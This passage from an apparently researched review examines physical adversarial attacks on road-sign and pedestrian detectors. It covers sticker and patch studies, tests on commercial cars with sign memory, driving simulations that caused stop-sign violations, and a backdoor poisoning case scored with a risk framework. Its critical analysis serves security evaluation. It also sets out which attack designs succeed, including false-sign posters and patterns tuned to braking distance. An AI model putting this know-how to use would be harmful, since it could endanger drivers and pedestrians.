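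The researchers made the attack easier by cropping every picture by hand to match the framing used to design it. When they cropped them partly at random, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label less often, in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

Hand-cropping also meant that the classifier did not have to find the sign in the street scene, as a detector must. The result therefore answers the argument about distance but not the claim about detectors. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their follow-up attack on YOLO. The other reply came from the critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

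Both sides assumed that a car decides by something like a majority vote over frames. They disagreed about which way the vote would go, and neither tested a car's actual decisions.

### How many trials is a video?

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The percentage of frames in which an attack works is therefore based on fewer independent tests than the number of frames.

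Suppose a researcher drives past a sign ten times and classifies 30 frames from each drive. The attack succeeds in 240 of the 300 frames, or 80%. If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. But suppose the attack worked in every frame of eight drives and in no frame of the other two, perhaps because the sun was behind the sign. The researcher then has only ten independent results, and eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

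Real footage usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per drive, and ρ measures how alike the results within one drive are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| ρ | Effective trials out of 300 frames | Approximate margin of error around 80% |
|---|---|---|
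| 0 | 300 | 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 44 | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 19 | 18 points |
| 1 | 10 | 25 points |

The drive-by results for stop signs come from very few drives. Eykholt and colleagues mention two consecutive recordings and don't give the number of frames. At 20 miles an hour, a car covers 250 feet in 8.5 seconds, so a phone filming 30 frames a second would supply about 26 frames if every tenth one were sampled. Driving more slowly or waiting at the sign would add frames (180 for a minute's wait), but not more approaches. The 84.8% figure therefore describes one set of stickers on one straight road, and the result of another drive could differ by much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

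The researchers also sampled every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change, as one would expect if neighbouring frames are near copies, but this doesn't add any drives. The stationary test has less of this repetition because each photograph was taken from a different position. Even so, 12 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of 52% to 96% if the positions were a random sample, which they weren't.

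### Hiding people

People look less alike than stop signs do, because they differ in shape, clothes and posture. Thys and colleagues printed a patch meant to hide people from a detector on cardboard about 40 centimetres square, which someone holds in front of their body. While designing the patch, they applied random rotations of up to 20° and random changes in size, brightness, contrast and noise.

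The best patch hid most of the people in the digital test. For the printed patch, the researchers give no success rate and say only that it seems to work "quite well" in video footage, so nobody can calculate how much less effective it was after printing. They also found that the holder has to keep it in the right place on the body, because the design process had always put it at the centre of the person.

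A print on clothing leaves the wearer's hands free, but cloth folds as the wearer moves. Later researchers therefore added simulated creases and stretching to the conditions they averaged over. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reviews patterns for T-shirts and a camouflage method with separate patches for the face, arms and legs. A larger printed area puts more of the pattern in the camera's view but makes the wearer more conspicuous to people.

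### Shared tests on photographs and real signs

Results can't be compared when each laboratory prints its own patches and chooses its own test location. Two public collections were meant to solve this problem.

For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues printed 60 patches, each designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places with their phones. A patch succeeded if the detector reported something at its position with a confidence above 0.30. The table compares digitally pasted patches with printed ones, each tested on the detector used to design it. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the picture.

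| Digital → printed | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object reported | 50% → 17% | 23% → 6% | 39% → 3% |
| Chosen object reported, small patches only | 7% → 15% | 3% → 1% | 5% → 1% |
| Any object reported | 89% → 43% | 70% → 20% | 78% → 29% |
| Any object reported, small patches only | 80% → 41% | 53% → 14% | 61% → 27% |

Much of the drop in the first row may come from patch size rather than printing, because the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among small patches, those designed for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object more often in print than digitally. The third row is better evidence that printing weakens attacks, because success with any object still fell by about half or more among small patches. Even there, the printed patches were usually smaller than the digital ones, so size may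 explain part of that drop too.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of photographs suggests. Each photographer received three patches, which accounts for all 60 patches, so it seems that one person took all the pictures of each patch. A patch may have done badly only because its photographer stood far away.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, used software to draw most of their patches onto photographs instead of printing them. They collected 14,651 real road signs from street photographs and worked out the perspective and lighting of each one so that the drawn patches would look realistic. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the drawn patches with the printed ones.

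They then compared attacks on these signs with a simpler simulation, common in earlier work, that pastes a drawn sign onto a random background. The patches were designed to hide signs or get them mislabelled. A small patch measures 10 × 10 inches, and a large one consists of two 10 × 20 inch rectangles. The table gives attack success rates with the signs grouped into 11 classes.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, real sign | Large patch, drawn sign | Large patch, real sign |
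|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overestimated how well the attack worked in every case, and by about half or more for small patches. It also poorly predicted which signs were easiest to attack. Lighting explained much of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

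The paper concludes that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. That is reasonable for small patches, but large ones still succeeded on more than four fifths of the real signs when the detector had no defence. Earlier road-sign attacks used patches about as large, which may be why they worked so well. The paper also understates how much small patches raised the share of missed signs in this grouped version. Its text gives an increase of 8 to 12 points, but the rates it lists rise by 23 to 32 points.

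The very low attack success rates against the adversarially trained DINO need caution because it has faced only a few attacks. Designing a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate from 0.1% to only 2.7%, but the researchers ask for more work before anyone relies on the result.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report much stronger digital results than those of 2019, but their physical evidence has not improved to match.

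*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, by Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (November 2025), has the most careful physical set-up. They built patches from blocks of uniform colour, which should survive distance better than fine detail. They showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen could show every patch in exactly the same position, so neither posture nor placement affected the comparison. It could also show random noise or plain black as a control. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away and viewed the cut-outs from up to 45° to the side.

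Yan, Hu and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square on people (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, April 2026). Zhu, Zhou and colleagues photographed printed patches on vehicles and people (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, April 2026).

| Study | Precision left in the digital test | Physical trials | Physical result |
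|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | 16.3% (92.2% with random noise) | Number of frames not given | Average detection scores, shown in charts |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.9% on YOLOv2, 28.4% on Faster R-CNN | 180: 20 at each of nine positions | Success rates, shown in a chart |
| Zhu and colleagues | 28.3% on average (50.5% with a white patch) | Number not given | Example pictures |

None of the three gives enough figures to calculate the loss between the digital and physical tests. Bagley and colleagues measure average precision digitally but the detector's average score physically, so the drops in the two tests can't be subtracted from each other. They say that the improvement over Thys and colleagues' older patch carries over to the physical test, but this only ranks the patches and doesn't show how much of the effect survives. The charts show that the effect tends to weaken with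 distance but has large, unexplained spikes.

When real people wore or held the patches, both the old and the new design failed under most shifts and rotations. The patches were also designed only for YOLOv2. They transferred to several other detectors in digital tests, but the paper says that the physical transfer results were "not good enough to be reported". The figures would still have been useful. The screen test also involved no printing, so it covers distance and angle but not the effects of ink, paper or cloth.

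Yan and colleagues state the number of trials clearly but tested only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, although few security cameras are that close to the people they film. A patch 24 centimetres wide spans 27° of the camera's view at 0.5 metres, but would span only 1.5° at 9 metres, the farthest distance in the cut-out test. With 20 trials per position, even 18 successes would leave the true rate between about 68% and 99%. They also don't explain what changed between trials.

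Zhu and colleagues write that their patch "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in the physical world, but they report no rate. The pictures show that the patch can work, but not how often it failed.

Even the digital figures differ between laboratories. Bagley and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both tested Thys and colleagues' patch method against YOLOv2 on the same set of pedestrian photographs, but one paper reports 25.0% average precision and the other 5.7%. That difference is larger than the improvement either paper claims over the older method on this detector, so an attack's advantage over other attacks means little unless the same laboratory tested them all in the same way.

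### The effort behind a working print

Studies of physical attacks seldom count anything beyond paper and ink, which cost little. An attacker also has to photograph the target, design the pattern, reach the object, check the result and often start again.

The access an attacker needs depends on the attack. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has to stand next to it and may be seen. Someone who wears a printed shirt needs no access to the camera but can't control its distance or angle. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks that project light onto an object. These leave no trace on the object, but daylight or street lighting can wash out the projection.

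Machines may also detect a visible pattern. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to look for patches, and it found 98% of the printed ones in their collection. A version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, which suggests that strong colours and busy texture were enough to reveal the patches. An attacker who knew about such a detector could probably design a patch to evade it, but the pattern would then have to meet yet another requirement.

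Published results rarely include failed attempts. Bagley and colleagues varied the number of colour blocks over 36 values, tried three settings for their shape, and designed patches with and without a smoothness penalty. If they tried every combination, they made 216 patches to get the two they feature. On a computer, the failures take only processing time, but an attacker working with printed patches has to print and test each one.

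Reporting only the best patch also inflates its reported success rate. Suppose ten patches each have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each one 20 times. By chance alone, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. In a fair test, the researcher would choose the best patch and then measure its success rate in new trials.

The choice of viewing conditions can matter even more. Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti stickers succeeded from 10 of the 15 positions, and the results varied sharply with distance:

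| Distance from the sign | Successes |
|---|---|
| 5 feet | 1 of 5 |
| 10 feet | 2 of 3 |
| 15 to 40 feet | 7 of 7 |

The same stickers on the same sign would have scored 100% in a test that started at 15 feet and 20% in a test at 5 feet. Choosing good conditions can be fair, since a real attacker can pick the sign, the street and the time of day. But then the effort of the attack includes finding a suitable place and waiting for suitable light, and the success rate applies only to that place and light.

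## Does fooling the recogniser make the vehicle fail?

A pattern that fools a detector in most video frames may still have no effect on the car. The car combines many frames before it displays a sign or brakes, and detecting the sign clearly once may be enough. In the largest published test on cars that people can buy, attacks that hide road signs nearly always failed. An attack that makes a false sign appear succeeded much more often in a smaller test.

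### Thirty combinations on four cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each car reads road signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. The researchers don't reveal which car model gave which result.

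The researchers chose three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between models in physical tests. RP2 is the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. None of the three had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their original success rates, and the rebuilt SIB had a higher success rate than the original (84.5% against 60.5%).

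The researchers designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limits, so testing six patterns on each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign.

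| Function | Unaltered sign displayed | Patterns that hid the sign | Car keeps a sign it has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), whereas the original papers report an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, and its developers had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here. Of the two successes, one came from SIB and the other from RP2, which had the lowest original rate, 18.9%.

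The two averages measure slightly different things, since the original papers mostly count frames and this test counts drives. Maps can't explain the failures, because the researchers put up the signs only for the test.

### What three runs can show

Both successful patterns worked in all three runs, which the paper calls "highly reliable (100%)". But an attack that works 29% of the time has a 2.5% chance of working three times in a row. The 95% interval for the success rate is therefore about 29% to 100% after three successes in three runs, and 0% to about 71% after three failures.

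Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably change nothing, because no combination gave a mixed result. That is a fair guess, but it doesn't narrow the interval for any one combination. Taken together, the 84 failed runs would rule out an average success rate above about 4% for those 28 combinations if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because each set of three used the same print and car under similar light.

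The small number of cars limits the result even more. One of the five functions had a weakness. If those five were a random sample, the share of such functions with a weakness could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. Even this range assumes that all of a brand's cars use the same system, so "at most" would be more accurate than "at least".

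Three runs per sign took over two hours for each car, because someone had to change the signs and drive back to the start every time. The researchers estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison.

### A sign once seen

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically retains an object for at most three seconds after last detecting it. Cars 2, 3 and 4 seem to keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it, however long that takes.

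With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and the outcomes at each are independent. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear with 10% probability at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

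The slow speed of the test therefore made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 25 mph it takes 4.5 seconds. If an attack hides the sign with 90% probability in each second, it hides it for the whole distance about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might have worked at normal speed.

However, memory can't fully explain why the patterns failed. Car 1 has no memory, and all six patterns still failed on it. Car 2 does remember stop signs, but two patterns each hid a stop sign from it for the whole approach.

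### Scoring attacks with memory included

Wang, Xie and colleagues built this effect into two formulas, so that others can estimate it without a fleet of cars. They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches of road, and f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in each stretch in which the attack works. If the approach is d metres long, the car travels at v metres per second, and it needs t seconds to store a sign, then it has m = d / (v · t) chances to store it. The scores are

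hiding success = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing success = 1 − [(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half averages 50% success across frames, but it scores 0% as a hiding attack and 100% as an appearing attack.

The researchers then rescored the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs up to 30 metres away and the detectors each attack was designed on. The last column averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

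| Attack | Frames hidden, average | Frames hidden, worst 5 metres | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Two attacks that seemed to work about half the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even though the attacker knew the detector completely. SIB kept about half of its success rate because it had no stretch where it mostly failed.

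These scores are rough because the experiments showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but did not establish the minimum time needed. For a car at 30 mph, putting RP2's rates into the formula gives about 15% if storage takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

The formulas also treat the moments as independent, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If an attack tends to work either for the whole drive or not at all, hiding a sign is easier than the formula implies and making one appear is harder. The low scores for RP2 and FTE don't depend on this assumption, because if one detected frame is enough for the car to store the sign, an attack can't hide the sign for a whole approach more often than it does in the stretch where it works least often.

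Including memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding version works in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but with memory included, hiding scores 45.1% and appearing 87.6%. On six other detectors, hiding scores 12.4% and appearing 64.2%.

Some refinements to attacks therefore hardly matter. One design for appearing attacks nests a small pattern inside a large one, so that it works both near and far away. This raised RP2's average success per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its score with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

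### Does a hidden stop sign cause a violation?

The commercial test recorded only what the cars displayed, not how they drove. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had earlier used simulation to test whether attacks that hide a stop sign would make a self-driving car run it.

They printed full-size stop signs with the attacks on them and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the line a car would drive. They used the videos to measure how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine stretches of road. A driving simulator then deleted detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a speed controller. They ran the simulation ten times for each attack at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

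No attack caused a violation, although the five attack-detector pairs had success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% on the detector alone. The car only needs to register the sign before it has to start braking, which at 30 mph is about 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still had a detection rate of 90.4% under the SIB attack, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

The highest of those detector-level rates, RP2's 71.2% on YOLOv2, also overstates the attack's effect. It averages the missed detections over all nine stretches, and YOLOv2 doesn't detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a "success rate" of 66.4%. RP2 therefore added about five percentage points, and most of the remaining misses were due to distance.

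Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances between where the detector first picks up the sign and where the car must start to brake. They also matched the sign sizes used in the design to how large the sign appears to a camera on a real approach, where it is small most of the time. The table gives the results for the redesigned attacks. The original versions caused no violations in any of these cases.

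| Redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph | Detector-level success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – | 71.2% → 87.8% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – | 53.3% → 70.4% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% | 41.0% → 62.3% |

The average rise is about 70 points. The 10% result was 0% before a further change to the pattern. The detector-level rate is a poor guide to whether the vehicle fails. In one intermediate version of RP2, correcting only the sign sizes raised that rate from 71.2% to 74.2%, but raised violations at 25 mph from 0% to 90%.

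The dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because they kept only cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. But their first table lists no violations with unaltered signs at any of the three speeds, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

The original attacks caused no violations, but ten runs without one are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 31%. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack still caused no violations with hard braking (6 metres per second squared), but with gentler braking (3.4) it caused them in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance at that speed from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign much earlier.

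The simulator probably helped the car too, because it deleted each detection independently at random. One of the trackers drops a sign after six missed frames in a row. At a 60% miss rate, any given six consecutive frames are all missed only about 5% of the time. In real video, misses come in runs, so long gaps are more common.

Attacks on pedestrian detection did more damage. The researchers tested a published T-shirt pattern on three detectors at the same three speeds, pasting it into video. Collisions occurred in about 47% of runs with the original design and about 82% with the redesigned one. The results include no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of those collisions.

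### False signs on the road and in simulation

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should work well on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using posters 60 centimetres square that look like logos or street art. They designed the posters with an image generator, which took 27 minutes per attack on one graphics card, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two older methods. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign.

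The researchers drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, compared with 6.67% for hiding. The gap fits the memory explanation, but the cars, the signs and the attack also differed, so memory is not the only possible reason for it. The researchers don't break down the 97% by car, sign or position, and they report no drives past an ordinary poster.

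The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the new attack's false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and three versions of older appearing attacks never made it stop. In an outdoor comparison, the detector recognized the new poster from 30 metres but one of the older ones only from about 15, which the researchers think is too late to affect the car's decision. A detection in a single frame may therefore change what a car displays without making it stop.

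Other recent work also tests the model in a driving loop, where the car's movement determines what its camera records next. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car drives at 85 km/h and brakes as soon as its detector reports a stop sign. It stopped for an unaltered sign but drove past an attacked one and ended up almost 15 metres farther on. The car brakes on the detector's output alone, so the test shows what happens when no other system can compensate.

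A driving system needs a control run, without the attack, even more than a detector does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) points out that the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition for simulated self-driving cars, penalizes running a stop sign only lightly, so many entrants may have learned to pay little attention to stop signs. An attack on such a car would seem to succeed every time, even if it had no effect, so the researchers had to look for a car that reliably stops.

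*Off the Rails* (2026) compared an adversarial patch with the right control, a patch with a random texture. On one recorded drive, the adversarial patch raised the collision rate of two planning models from 16.7% to 33.3% and that of a third from 8.3% to 25.0%, while the random patch left the rates unchanged. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth. If the test had only twelve cases, each rise amounts to two extra collisions.

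An attack can also do harm without causing a collision. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker switches between patches to steer the victim's car along a route the attacker has chosen, while the car appears to drive normally. The evaluation measures how closely the car follows that route and how often it breaks traffic rules. Fewer violations help the attacker because they make the hijacking harder to notice.

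Many new attack papers still measure only the effect on the detector. Zhu and colleagues present their 2026 patches as a threat to autonomous driving, but they use the CARLA simulator only to produce images for the detector, and they measure damage by mAP.

### Brakes and drivers

Even when an attack misleads the driving software, other parts of the car or the driver may prevent an accident. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured this for OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They simulated patches by injecting errors into the software of the size that earlier patches had caused, so the experiment starts from an attack that has already succeeded.

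The study used 360 simulated drives in six risky situations, such as a car cutting in. Every attacked drive without protection ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 drives that were not attacked. The table shows the share of accidents that each form of protection prevented.

| Protection | False distance to the car ahead | False lane curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
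| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, limits on the software's commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Protection with a separate sensor prevented all the accidents caused by a false distance, compared with a fifth without one. No form of protection prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by a false lane, except a driver who reacted within one second, who prevented 77.5%.

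In the last column, the driver alone did better than the driver with every safeguard switched on. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that the command limits are the cause. With those limits and no emergency braking, the driver prevented only 38.3%, and adding the brakes raised that to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the result to the emergency brakes overriding the driver.

These safeguards would do little about a hidden stop sign at an empty junction. The emergency braking in this study responds to the car ahead, and the simulated driver reacts to other cars, lane markings and speed.

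### Safer cars or a few weak functions?

One reading of the commercial test is that cars are safer than detector-level figures suggest. The evidence is fairly good for hiding attacks. Published attacks failed on four of the five functions, and the 2023 simulation found no violations with its standard settings, though for a different reason. Sign memory and braking distance both make an average over frames a poor guide to what the car does.

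But neither test used attacks designed to account for memory or braking distance. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the same methods to account for braking distance, the attacks caused violations in most runs. Nobody has yet published a comparable redesign against commercial cars with sign memory. The first reading also doesn't apply to appearing attacks, for which detector-level figures may understate the danger.

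The commercial test may also miss some damage because of how it defines success. It counts an attack as a failure if the car displays the stop sign only in the last few metres, but a car that relied on that detection at 35 mph would run the sign.

The second reading is that a few commercial functions are weaker than the models researchers study. Car 2's stop-sign function is the only example, but its results are hard to explain by luck. If RP2's chance of success on each run were the 18.9% reported for other models, the probability of three successes in a row would be 0.7%. For SIB, at 46.1%, it would be about 10%. Across 30 combinations, chance could produce one or two cases of three successes out of three, but it should then also have produced some combinations with one or two successes, and there were none.

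Wang, Xie and colleagues can't say why this function is weak. They suggest that the manufacturer may have set it to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older model. They told the manufacturer about the result.

Both readings can be true because the outcome depends on whether the attacker is targeting a particular model. On this evidence, altering a sign to affect whatever car comes past would mostly fail. But an attacker who has chosen a model can rent one and test patterns in a quiet car park. For car 2's stop-sign function, testing six patterns was enough to find two that worked in every run.

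## Can effort and damage be combined into one risk figure?

Someone deciding whether to protect a vision model would find one number easier to use than separate figures for distance, passes, queries, money and missed signs. Risk analysts usually get such a number by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by the damage it would cause. For attacks on vision models, the damage depends on the product that uses the model, and the probability depends partly on how much effort the attacker needs. Several published methods attempt such a figure, but none covers both effort and damage.

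### A backdoor in a street-sign classifier

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) set out a Risk Measurement Framework and tried it on one attack. They followed ISO/IEC 27004, an international standard for measuring how well an organisation protects its information. Under that standard, an analyst measures chosen attributes, combines the measurements using formulas, and compares the results with decision criteria to get an indicator that managers can act on.

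The target was a small undefended network that classifies German street signs. The researchers used a backdoor attack, altering half of the training images so that the model would assign pictures with the trigger to label 10. They measured the damage with four scores, including precision and recall, which are averaged over the kinds of sign, and the F1-score, which combines the two.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
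|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Poisoned | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The recorded effort was 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 GB of graphics card memory. A step is a sub-goal the attacker must reach, such as choosing a trigger or training a surrogate model. Ten steps concern what the attacker must know, six concern the attacker's goal, and five concern whether the wrong label is specific or random.

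Schröder and Breier had hoped to derive a single risk value, but they kept damage, steps, time and computing resources as four separate values. Seconds, megabytes and steps have no common unit, and the researchers had no measurements of other attacks to scale them against. Adding the effort figures gives a total that depends on the units chosen. For the same attack, the total is about 9,205 with time in seconds and memory in megabytes, and memory makes up 88% of it. With time in minutes and memory in gigabytes, the total is about 55, and memory makes up 15%.

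### Checking the damage score

The damage score does combine several measurements. Schröder and Breier subtract each poisoned score from 1 and add up the results, which they give as 4.62. But the scores in the table give

(1 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.01) = 3.89

Four such terms can't add up to more than 4, so 4.62 is impossible under the stated method. The paper also reports a damage of 0.1 for the original model, but the value calculated from its scores is 0.22.

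The sum would still be a poor measure if the arithmetic were corrected. The F1-score is calculated from precision and recall, so the sum counts much of the same failure several times. It also treats all errors alike, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than confusing two speed limits.

The poisoned scores also don't show what the attack did to ordinary pictures. The network has 43 outputs. If it gave every picture the same label, its recall would be 1 for one kind of sign and 0 for the other 42, an average of 0.023. The reported 0.02 is therefore what one would expect either if nearly all the test pictures carried the trigger and the model labelled them all as 10, or if the model had stopped working.

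Those two outcomes would be very different for the attacker. A useful backdoor leaves the model accurate on unaltered pictures, so that the owner doesn't notice the attack. An owner who saw 6% accuracy on unaltered signs would throw the model away. The paper doesn't report the poisoned model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers can't tell from its figures how dangerous the backdoor was.

### What the effort figures omit

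The largest omission is access to the training data. The attacker altered half of it, which would be about 66,500 pictures if the researchers used all 133,000 they describe. An outsider would have to break into the company, bribe someone, or publish a poisoned collection and hope that the company uses it. The 21 steps include none of this effort. The attacker must also place the trigger on a real sign later, which takes physical access.

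The number of steps depends on how the analyst divides the task. "Train a surrogate" could be one step or four: get data, choose a network, train it and check it. The researchers used a software library that already contains the attack, so someone who follows their example could do much of the work with a few function calls. The number of steps also doesn't measure difficulty, since choosing a trigger and getting the training data would each count as one step.

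The time includes training the network, which the owner would have to do anyway. The memory figure of 8.1 GB is doubtful too. The network has about 1.4 million weights, which fill less than 6 MB, while the graphics card has 8 GB. The researchers built the network with Keras, which usually runs on TensorFlow, and TensorFlow reserves nearly all of a card's memory by default. The figure therefore probably reflects the size of the card, not the minimum the attack needs.

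Schröder and Breier rate the result as a critical risk, the highest of three levels in a European telecommunications standard. They cite the high damage and the attacker's low effort. But they write that they have no comparable data on effort, so they have no basis for calling it low. The case study does list things to record, and if other researchers recorded them for many attacks, they could at least rank the attacks on each scale.

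### Scoring the defences

The framework takes several of its attributes from *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020). That method does produce a single figure, but it scores an organisation's protective measures rather than an attack.

To compare a combined risk figure with the alternatives, suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to block photographs of weapons. Moderators check some of the pictures that get through, and the company is considering adversarial training.

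The method gives each protective measure a number from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to security, and this number stays the same from one evaluation to the next. Breier and colleagues use separate numbers for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and for preventing attacks and responding to them. The assessor chooses another number from 0 to 5 for how relevant the measure is to the asset at risk. The example covers only the prevention of attacks on integrity, meaning the correctness of the filter's answers. The weight of measure i is

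weight of i = (contribution of i × relevance of i) / sum of the same product over all measures

The assessor then scores how well the company has implemented each measure, from 0 to 1. The asset's protection score is the sum of each measure's weight multiplied by its implementation score.

| Measure | Contribution × relevance | Weight | Implementation now | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
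| Adversarial training | 4 × 5 = 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Checks by moderators | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checks on training data | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Protection score | | | 0.38 | 0.68 |

A company with several assets multiplies each protection score by the asset's share of the total value and adds up the results.

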